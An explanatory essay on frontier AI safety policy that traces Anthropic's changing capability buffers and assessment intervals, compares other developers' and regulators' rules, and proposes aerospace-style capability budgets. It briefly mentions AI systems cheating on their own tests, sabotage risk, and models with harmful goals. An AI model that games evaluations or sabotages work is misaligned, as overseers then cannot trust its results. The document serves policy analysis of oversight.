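Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a three-month interval between assessments and a 6× buffer, and reserved 1 percent of compute for elicitation, according to the list of changes at the end of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). GovAI, an AI governance research group, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level.

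After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days late.
- Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.
- The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the 6× buffer.

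For that domain, the company relied on observation and rough predictions because its methods could not produce confident predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. Its reasoning is weaker for skills that improve suddenly, as ARC-AGI-3 scores did in 2026.

In October 2024, Anthropic rewrote the rules. It now had to carry out a comprehensive assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. As METR quotes the policy, either of two conditions was enough:

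- The model had gained 4× or more in effective compute.
- Six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated.

The second condition is a calendar limit because Anthropic had no way to measure those improvements more precisely. The company said the old three-month limit had led its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods.

The company also removed the 6× buffer. Instead, it had to argue that its models were far enough below each threshold, using informal estimates of how further training and research would change their evaluation results. It called a precise buffer an "aspirational goal" that the science of evaluation could not yet support.

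In March 2025, Anthropic dropped another way of preparing early, its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below. It did so because dangerous capabilities do not develop in neat groups, and it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

### Version 3.0 and later

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced that promise with a list of measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do and a list of measures it recommends for the whole industry.

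Anthropic's reason is that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company still commits to delaying development in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model, clearly leads its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It says it may also pause in other circumstances.

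Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, keeps capability thresholds but has no numerical buffer and no assessment interval based on effective compute. Instead, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and its riskiest internal ones. It must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy does not put a number on "significantly".

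How much a model can improve between reports depends on the pace of progress. To explain another rule, Anthropic gives an example in which developers use three times as much compute each year and their methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 9× a year. At double that rate of progress, it grows 9 × 9 = 81× a year. The old limits and the new reporting intervals compare as follows:

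| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow 4× | Time to grow 6× | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9× | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 1.7× | 3× |
| 81× | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 3× | 9× |

Six months of progress fits within the old 6× buffer at the slower rate but exceeds it at the faster rate. The 9× is only an example, but if Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, as METR estimates, a fixed number of months allows more growth than before. Anthropic still publishes test results with new models between Risk Reports, so the table does not show how long a model goes untested.

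Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of progress doubled, probably because of AI, and seemed likely to accelerate further. It has revised this definition twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". It adds that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements may be sensible. These would work as alert levels, but the policy doesn't set any.

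### How Anthropic handled Claude Opus 4.6

Developers publish their test results for a new model in a system card. In the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Ruling this out took more subjective judgement than the company wanted.

Under the policy then in force, crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model with harmful goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. The company concluded in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But when it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so it published one for Opus 4.6.

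Opus 4.5 thus served as an alert level. Engineers only had to judge whether Opus 4.6 was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which is easier than estimating how far it was from the threshold. But nobody knows how much room this left. If Opus 4.5 was already very close to the threshold, a slightly better model could have crossed it without being clearly more capable.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others

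Other developers also describe when they will test again, but mostly without numbers. METR quotes these triggers from the policies in force in December 2025:

| Developer | What prompts a new assessment | Which later gains count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, or a change that may bring a system to a threshold its safeguards do not cover | New features, fine-tuning access, released weights, updates with unexpectedly large gains |
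| Google DeepMind | New capabilities or a material increase in performance | Gains in later versions, until it retires the model or deploys a better one |
| Microsoft | At least every six months | Fine-tuning and better tools |
| Amazon | A major update that could meaningfully raise capabilities | Gains from such updates |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | All gains by the next quarterly test |

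OpenAI has two main capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could significantly increase an existing risk, such as by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before deployment. A model reaches "Critical" if it could create an unprecedented threat, and OpenAI then also requires safeguards during development.

OpenAI tests a model at its most capable settings, with the best scaffolding available, and uses a version that almost never refuses dangerous questions. The company still regards the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because tools and elicitation keep improving, but it does not say how much margin to add for this. A model that tests just below the High threshold could therefore be treated as below it, even though OpenAI expects some people to get more out of the model than its testers did.

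OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold. This leaves some room, because OpenAI has to examine a model before it is certain to be dangerous. But OpenAI's examples of such deployments all involve something the company does itself, and don't include gains that other companies get from their own software, as Strands Agents and Nvidia did with Claude Opus 5.

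Google DeepMind tests models with scaffolding and other aids to approximate the systems people are likely to build with them. It uses automated benchmarks to check for material increases in performance, sometimes on several candidate versions of a model. This avoids a full assessment after every small change, but if the benchmarks miss an improvement in one dangerous skill, they will not trigger the full assessment that could have found it. The company does not publish a general figure for the gap between its alert thresholds and its critical levels.

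Microsoft's six-month check covers the gap in OpenAI's examples most directly, because the company looks for progress in fine-tuning and tools even if it has not changed the model. Meta also considers that a model able to automate AI research might help people improve its capabilities.

G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, can avoid some in-depth testing by comparing models. If its model scores lower on relevant benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below a threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below the threshold too. This comparison works only if testers have brought out both models' abilities equally well. Otherwise, a model could look weaker or stronger than a rival depending on its setup, as GPT-5.6 Sol could on ARC-AGI-3.

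### The European safety margin

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code has them divide each serious risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It also requires them to include an appropriate safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

Under the code, this single margin should account for capability growth after the assessment, measurement error from incomplete elicitation, and the possibility that safeguards fail or users get around them. Developers can choose the margin's size and how to calculate it.

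Under a provision METR quotes, signatories must also act before proceeding if it is reasonably foreseeable that a risk will soon become unacceptable. A developer therefore can't rely only on a model's current passing score if it expects the next update to bring the model across a threshold.

Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at points they choose, which can be based on time, training compute, the computing power a model uses to answer, or the tools it can use. Developers must update their report to the EU's AI Office whenever something seriously undermines their reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

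California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, has developers define their own capability thresholds. They must publish their risk assessments for each new or substantially modified model. They also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The provisions METR quotes on thresholds and assessments do not specify a buffer.

### Limits on the pace of growth

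The SAFE AI Act, a proposed US law, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

The proposal is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the length of software tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in that time. Officials would also have to choose a measure of growth to enforce a limit. Measuring effective compute requires estimating how much methods have improved, and time horizon estimates are uncertain and cover only some kinds of work.

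In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors.

Under this proposal, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

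### Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait

Anthropic has already taken two smaller steps on its own. It delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the main reason is to allow time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. ABC News reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January.

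Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving future models. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls this an experiment.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The model's median estimate is that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how much the waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

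| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
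| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

These figures all come from one model, so they are not independent, and Lifland calls those for the 60-to-90-day wait highly uncertain. Lifland also assumes that Anthropic keeps the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, and that the longer wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

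The training delay gains so little time because other research continues, and developers can presumably use the methods they discover in the meantime to train the next model. The waits have a larger effect because they apply to every new generation. Even then, Gould and Bostock explain, researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Häggström considers the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models remained before humans lost control, and nothing improved during the waits, the waits would delay that loss by only 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half of that, partly because they allow for continuing research. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop altogether. Amodei rejects this, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that building it safely is possible.

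A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the training delay was a real pause. Anthropic might have finished pretraining other models and planned to use those weeks and the computing power for later stages of training. Outsiders can't easily check this, but another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception.

Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to improve its security and alignment. The delay's value for that purpose depends on how much safety work the company can finish in six weeks, and it would get the full six weeks even if dangerous capabilities arrived only two or three days later than they otherwise would have. Two or three days is a poor result if the purpose is to slow capabilities down.

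### Can buffers without numbers be trusted?

Without a number, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has kept enough room, because two people can look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment, but says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It would prefer that outside bodies, ideally with legal authority, judge developers' arguments.

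So far, Anthropic has to arrange an external review only if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, asks for one.

A number in a company policy gives little protection if the company can remove it. Anthropic missed its three-month deadline by three days and then doubled the interval, though it argues that the extra time improved the late evaluations. It failed to design one set of tests around the 6× buffer and then dropped the buffer. Its promise to pause now depends partly on what its competitors do. Each change had a plausible reason, but all three made the policy easier to comply with.

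Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a "living document". It publishes every change, and its board must approve each one after consulting the trust. The company also says it will try not to weaken the goals in its published roadmap of safety work simply because it has failed to meet them, but this commitment doesn't cover its thresholds or reporting intervals.

A law would be harder for a developer to change, but officials would face the same measurement problem. Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but expects its judgements to be disputed because the science of risk assessment is still weak. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Regulators could measure that use without agreeing on how close a company's models are to a threshold.

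## Could AI developers budget capability growth as aerospace budgets mass?

AI developers could budget capability in much the same way as aerospace engineers budget mass, but they lack the records to set reliable numbers. In a hypothetical case, a developer that must keep its models from completing 40-hour tasks would have to act once they completed tasks of about 7 hours in testing, because later gains and abilities the tests missed could make up the difference. Some aerospace practices would help even if those numbers were wrong.

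### What others have proposed

The most direct proposal comes from *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI. It suggests that developers demonstrate a "margin of safety" between the current model and a plausible version with dangerous capabilities, and track that gap with tasks of varying difficulty. The dangerous capabilities could come from the model itself or from software built around it. The catalogue mentions safety factors of 4 or more for fasteners on critical structures. Where such a large margin is impractical, it suggests more frequent inspections or more cautious assumptions.

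This proposal borrows the structural factor of safety rather than the growth allowance. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) does the same, citing the factors that protect lifts and aircraft against unexpected loads. A factor of safety stays the same throughout a project, whereas a growth allowance shrinks as the design matures.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise developers to set thresholds conservatively, because risk estimates are uncertain and tests may miss some abilities. They suggest a threshold about halfway to human expert level if a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Suppose the threshold is a 30 percent improvement, and a trial measuring how much a model helps people finds 22 percent, with a confidence interval from 12 to 32. The average is below the threshold but the upper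 end is above it, so Raman and colleagues would call for a larger trial.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) bases its proposal on bank regulation, which makes banks hold more capital against riskier assets. Developers of riskier models would have to spend more on safety and independent audits and accept tighter limits on tools and deployment. These requirements would tighten when capabilities across the industry grow faster and relax when growth slows.

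Mehta also counts the hours that expert testers spend attacking a model to find its weaknesses, weighted by the testers' independence and access. With Mehta's provisional weights, 100 hours by a fully independent tester count as 100 if the tester can examine the model's internals, but as 20 if the tester can only send it questions. A model with few counted hours needs a larger buffer, much as a part that has only been sketched needs a larger growth allowance than one with finished drawings.

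*Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes dividing each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", skills that a model must have before it can have the dangerous one. A model that reached one of these would trigger protective measures before it reached the full capability.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the closest existing practice to a growth allowance. Developers set a buffer, measured in effective compute or in months, and run tests to show that a model is at least that far from a threshold. A capability budget modeled on a mass budget would add a figure for each expected gain and a separate margin for unexpected ones.

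### Matching the parts

The parts of the two budgets correspond roughly as follows:

| Mass budget | Capability budget |
|---|---|
| Basic mass | Assessed capability, with nothing added to the test result |
| Mass growth allowance | Gains the developer expects later, and abilities the test probably missed |
| Predicted mass | Assessed capability plus those gains |
| Mass margin | Room for gains nobody foresaw |
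| Allowance plus margin | Capability buffer |
| Allowable mass | Capability threshold |
| Milestones | Start of training, checkpoints, end of training, internal use, release, major updates |

Aerospace engineers keep measurement uncertainty out of the growth allowance because an error in a mass estimate can go either way. Weak elicitation, by contrast, makes a model look less capable than it is, just as an early layout that omits brackets and bolts makes a box look lighter than it will be. A model that cheats on its tests can look more capable than it is, but a developer can't count on the two errors to cancel out.

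The threshold is a looser match. A rocket's power sets the limit on a satellite's mass, but people choose a capability threshold, and the right place for it depends on their safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the relationship as:

change in gap = growth in AI capability − growth in control

If control improves as fast as capability, the gap between them stays constant. A constant gap may already be dangerous, though, and a widening one may be acceptable for a while. Better safeguards can raise the limit on capability, as a more powerful Saturn V raised the mass limit for the Lunar Module. Crossing a threshold doesn't have to end a project, but the developer usually needs stronger safeguards, much as the builder of a heavier satellite may need a bigger rocket.

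Milestones are harder to define for AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that in traditional engineering, once engineers have validated a system against fixed requirements, the case for its safety changes little until the next design change or certification. But an AI model's behaviour depends closely on the instructions, data and tools people give it, and these change all the time.

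Goddard Space Flight Center has a rule that engineers should requalify heritage hardware for each new application, taking into account changes in its design, environment and use. By the same reasoning, a model that passed its tests as a chatbot would need a new assessment before anyone connected it to laboratory equipment, even if its weights had not changed.

### A budget for a 40-hour threshold

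Suppose a developer must have stronger safeguards before its models reach a time horizon of 40 hours, the length of task that they complete half the time. These inputs are all illustrative:

| Source of growth or error | Illustrative assumption | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Further training and new models | Capability doubles every four months, and the next assessment is six months away | 2^(6/4) = 2.83 |
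| Later tools | Users get half as much again from the model | 1.5 |
| Weak elicitation | The test missed some of what the model can do | 1.3 |

The factors multiply:

total = 2.83 × 1.5 × 1.3 ≈ 5.5

highest acceptable assessed level = 40 / 5.5 ≈ 7.3 hours

If capability doubles every three months instead, the first factor rises to 4 and the total to 7.8. The assessed level can then be at most about 5.1 hours.

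The allowance, a factor of 5.5, is an increase of about 450 percent, far larger than any in aerospace. The European Space Agency's early studies add 44 percent to an entirely new spacecraft. Factors this large are easier to count in doublings, which add up as kilograms do. Training accounts for 1.5 doublings, tools for 0.58 and elicitation for 0.38, or about 2.5 in total.

This budget has no margin yet. If the developer reserves a factor of 1.5 for unforeseen gains, the highest acceptable level drops from 7.3 to 4.8 hours. If the doubling time then shortened from four months to three, the total would rise by a factor of 1.4, which would use up nearly all of that margin.

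More frequent assessments reduce the room a developer needs. With the other inputs unchanged and no margin, the limits are:

| Time to next assessment | Training factor | Total factor | Highest assessed level (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.83 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Three months | 1.68 | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| One month | 1.19 | 2.3 | 17.2 |

The 2024 catalogue's suggestion to inspect more often when margins are small works in the same way. A fixed factor of 4, as used for fasteners, would set the limit at 10 hours in every row, which is too high for a developer that waits six months between tests and stricter than necessary for one that tests every month.

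Multiplying the factors may count some gains twice. Developers improve their tools along with their models, so the four-month doubling may already include part of the gain from later tools. If it includes all of that gain, the total falls to 3.7 and the limit rises to 10.9 hours. Spacecraft teams make a similar mistake when they add margin to figures that other teams have already padded.

The success rate that defines the threshold can matter more than all three factors together. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes code to spread through a network and cause damage, and uses a 10 percent success rate as the threshold. If the steepness b of METR's task-length curve is 1, a model completes 10 percent of tasks that are nine times as long as its time horizon. If a 10 percent success rate on 40-hour tasks were dangerous, the time horizon would have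 to stay below 40 / 9 = 4.4 hours. To allow for later growth, the developer would have to divide this limit by 5.5 and act at an assessed time horizon of about 48 minutes.

### What remains at release

The four-month doubling describes successive models, not a single finished one, so a model's training factor drops to 1 once the developer stops changing it. The other two factors remain because users will still find better tools and the test may have missed something. Their product is 1.5 × 1.3 = 1.95, which puts the limit at 20.5 hours.

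A satellite's growth allowance reaches zero when engineers weigh the finished vehicle. A capability allowance can't, which makes it more like a power budget, where engineers still hold a margin at launch. With illustrative factors again, the allowance might change as follows:

| Stage | Training | Tools | Elicitation | Total | Highest assessed level (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training, six months to next test | 2.83 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
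| Finished, on the developer's computers | 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.95 | 20.5 |
| The same, after more thorough testing | 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.65 | 24.2 |
| Finished, with weights published | 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 | 5.85 | 6.8 |

In the last row, the training factor covers fine-tuning by other people. The tools factor is larger because it has to cover all the years people may use the model, not just the months until the next test. Publishing the weights would therefore lower the limit below its level during training. The training factor also applies again each time a developer updates a model it hosts itself.

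### Capability has no agreed unit

Engineers can check their mass estimates by weighing the finished satellite. AI developers can only retest a model with better tools, and the new result is still only a lower bound on its capability. Mehta notes that capability has "no accounting identity to audit". A satellite's mass must equal the sum of its parts' masses, but a model's skills do not add up to a total that anyone can check.

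Even a simple rule like Raman and colleagues' "halfway" is ambiguous without a unit. For a 40-hour threshold, halfway measured in hours is 20 hours, which is one four-month doubling below the threshold. Measured in doublings from a one-hour task, halfway is 6.3 hours, which leaves more than ten months.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a single measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The measure would ideally include some private tests, so that companies could not easily game it, and might give more weight to risky skills. A general index would make companies easier to compare, but it could hide a sudden gain in one dangerous skill.

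Spacecraft engineers keep separate budgets for mass, power, memory and processor time, each in its own unit. An AI developer could likewise keep a separate budget for each capability threshold, for example in hours for automated research and in novices' success rates for biological weapons.

Pistillo's precursory capabilities could be used for skills that have no natural scale. If a dangerous task requires eight skills and a model lacks three, the developer knows which three to watch for, though not how soon the model will acquire them. Pistillo acknowledges that experts may never agree on the list of precursory capabilities, and that an ISO standard usually takes about three years. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in that time. Pistillo proposes starting with the capabilities experts already agree on, and letting developers adopt a first version through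 the Frontier Model Forum before the standards bodies finish.

Separate budgets don't help if the threshold is vague. The Google DeepMind paper gives the example of a model that "meaningfully increases" the harm an amateur could do by helping them build a biological weapon. Until somebody defines "meaningfully" and decides which weapons count, a developer has no limit to measure its buffer from.

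### Developers usually want the growth

Extra mass on a satellite is nearly always unwelcome, but AI developers train models to make them more capable, so they have a reason to use up any margin in a capability budget. Amodei, for example, names AI's great benefits as one reason not to stop development.

Aircraft customers want growth too. The F-35's owners kept adding sensors and weapons because they wanted a better fighter, and spare cooling would have let them add these without wearing out the engine. A cooling budget doesn't prevent such additions, but engineers can use it to work out when the aircraft will need a better cooling system. AI developers could use a capability budget in the same way, to work out when they will need stronger safeguards. In the 40-hour example, a developer whose models reach 7.3 hours has six months to prepare them.

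The F-35's owners pay for the engine wear themselves, while people outside an AI company would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model. The company therefore has less reason to respect its own limit, which weakens the reply above.

One of the AI Futures Project's proposals tries to change that incentive by limiting risk instead of capability. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government would cap it. A company could keep improving its models as long as it had a strong case that they were safe. The group warns that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a poor version of the scheme could crowd out rules that are harder to game.

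### Few records to set the percentages

Aerospace growth allowances are based on records of past projects. There seems to be no comparable public record of how much capability AI developers expected a model to gain after its assessment and how much it actually gained.

Aerospace engineers also had few records of mass growth for decades after they began setting aside mass for it. AI developers could build a record much faster, since new models appear every few months, while aircraft and spacecraft take years to develop. ARC Prize published scores for four successive OpenAI models in 2026.

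For each assessment, a developer would record the score, the test setup and the gains it expected from training, tools and better elicitation. Later it would add the best result anyone achieved and the cause of the improvement. Suppose that across 20 such forecasts, later tools raised capability by more than the expected factor of 1.5 in eight cases, and by more than 2.2 in four. A developer willing to accept a one-in-five risk of exceeding its allowance would use 2.2 instead of 1.5. In the 40-hour example, the limit for a finished model would fall from 20.5 to 14 hours.

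Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice already have a reason to keep such a record. Under the code's clause on safety margins, quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), they must consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer can know how accurate its forecasts were only by comparing them with what happened.

Old records could mislead if the pace of progress changes. Mehta would base buffers on growth over a recent period, from weeks to a few quarters long. A shorter period reflects the current pace better but contains fewer cases, so the estimates are noisier.

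Developers also have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that the aircraft software standard DO-178C can define how rigorous the safety work must be for a given level of risk, but frontier AI has no such standard. A record of forecasts would show how often an allowance had been too small, but someone would still have to choose an acceptable failure rate.

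### Released weights cannot be recalled

Grumman was still reducing the Lunar Module's mass when its design was almost finished. An AI developer can't similarly reduce a model's capabilities once it has published the weights, because other people have copies. Raman and colleagues contrast this with a closed model, which the developer can quickly withdraw because users reach it only through the developer's service.

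Publishing a model's weights is a point of no return, like launching a satellite. Engineers can't remove mass from a satellite after launch, so they have to do it beforehand. The 2024 catalogue suggests that a developer first offer a model through its own service, and publish the weights only if it is confident that the risk is minimal. In the meantime, the developer could also measure how much other people's tools add to the model's capabilities, and replace part of its growth allowance with that measurement.

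A thief who leaked a model's weights would in effect launch it early, because leaked weights are as hard to recall as published ones. In the example, a model on the developer's own computers with an assessed level of 15 hours would be well within its limit of 20.5. If somebody stole and published its weights, it would be at more than twice the limit for an open model. The larger limit for closed models is therefore safe only if the developer can protect the weights.

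### Gains can come in jumps

A doubling time describes average progress, but a single skill may go from failure to success between two tests. Mass estimates can jump too, as the F-35B's did when its engineers first estimated the airframe in detail. Margin exists for such surprises, but a developer's margin of 1.5 would cover a jump from 7 to 10 hours but not one from 7 to 40.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends testing a model both at the threshold and within a certain margin of it. For a 40-hour threshold, that might mean including 10- and 20-hour tasks to show the developer when the model is getting closer. Mehta would normally size the buffer according to recent growth, but would tighten the controls at once after a bad result on a dangerous-capability test. The AI Futures Project says companies might need explicit contingency plans in case a training run produces a more capable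 model than they expected.

No reasonable margin covers the largest jumps in capability. The last defence against them is to test each new model before anyone uses it, including inside the company, and to keep it out of use if it fails. Similarly, an overweight satellite stays on the ground, however suddenly it gained the weight.

### Practices that need no common unit

Mehta warns that ratios and buffers built on layers of estimates could create false assurance, and proposes calibrating them through exercises. The same warning applies to the 7.3 hours in the example. But several aerospace practices would be useful even if every number in the example were wrong.

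A developer can use a simple list to separate expected from unforeseen growth. Before training, it writes down the gains it expects, such as better memory or longer reasoning. When the model later improves, the developer checks whether the cause was on the list. Several unlisted gains in a row would show that the developer doesn't understand the model's growth well, even if the model is still far from any threshold. Under the EU code, a developer needs only a single safety margin, and one that tracks only total growth could miss this warning.

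Reviewers can also be suspicious of early claims of maturity. The Space and Missile Systems Center, for example, grades a small allowance red when it appears early in a program. An AI developer would be making such a claim if it said that its first test had found everything a model could do and that later tools would add nothing. In the 40-hour example, setting those two factors to 1 would raise the limit from 7.3 to 14.1 hours without changing the model. Mehta suggests that companies publish two figures, one based on their own assumptions and one on standard tables, so that outsiders can see the difference. Bank regulators introduced a similar check after banks chose flattering assumptions.

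One office should control the margin. Suppose three teams each make an update that multiplies a model's capability by 1.3. Each update fits within a margin of 1.5, so all three would pass if each team checked only its own work, but together they multiply capability by about 2.2. A central office would calculate the combined effect and decide which updates to allow, as a mass control board does.

The customer has a seat on that board. The nearest equivalent at an AI company might be the outside evaluators with employee-like access whom Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Both arrangements could let outsiders check how much of a margin is left, though neither gives them control of it.

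Finally, a developer can decide in advance how it will respond when the margin runs out, for example by testing sooner, restricting tools, adding safeguards or stopping further training. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* similarly says that experts should agree on thresholds while they design an evaluation, rather than debate them after seeing the results. The AI Futures Project also proposes that companies put a named person in charge of responding to signs of misalignment, with the power to withdraw a model from internal use.

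As with mass, the predicted level should trigger a response, not the assessed level. Suppose a model starts at 7 hours, with six months until the next full assessment. With a growth factor of 5.5, its predicted level is about 39 hours, just under the threshold. Three months later, a quick check gives 14 hours, when the developer expected about 12. The growth factor for the remaining three months is 3.3, so the predicted level rises to about 46 hours, which is over the threshold. The developer would have to respond now, although the model has reached only about a third of the threshold.

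Some responses are easier to carry out if everyone has agreed to them beforehand. An AI developer could give a model a new tool or wider access on the terms George Low set for extra equipment on Apollo 12, agreeing to withdraw it first if the next test used up the margin. This would work only while the model stayed on the developer's own computers.
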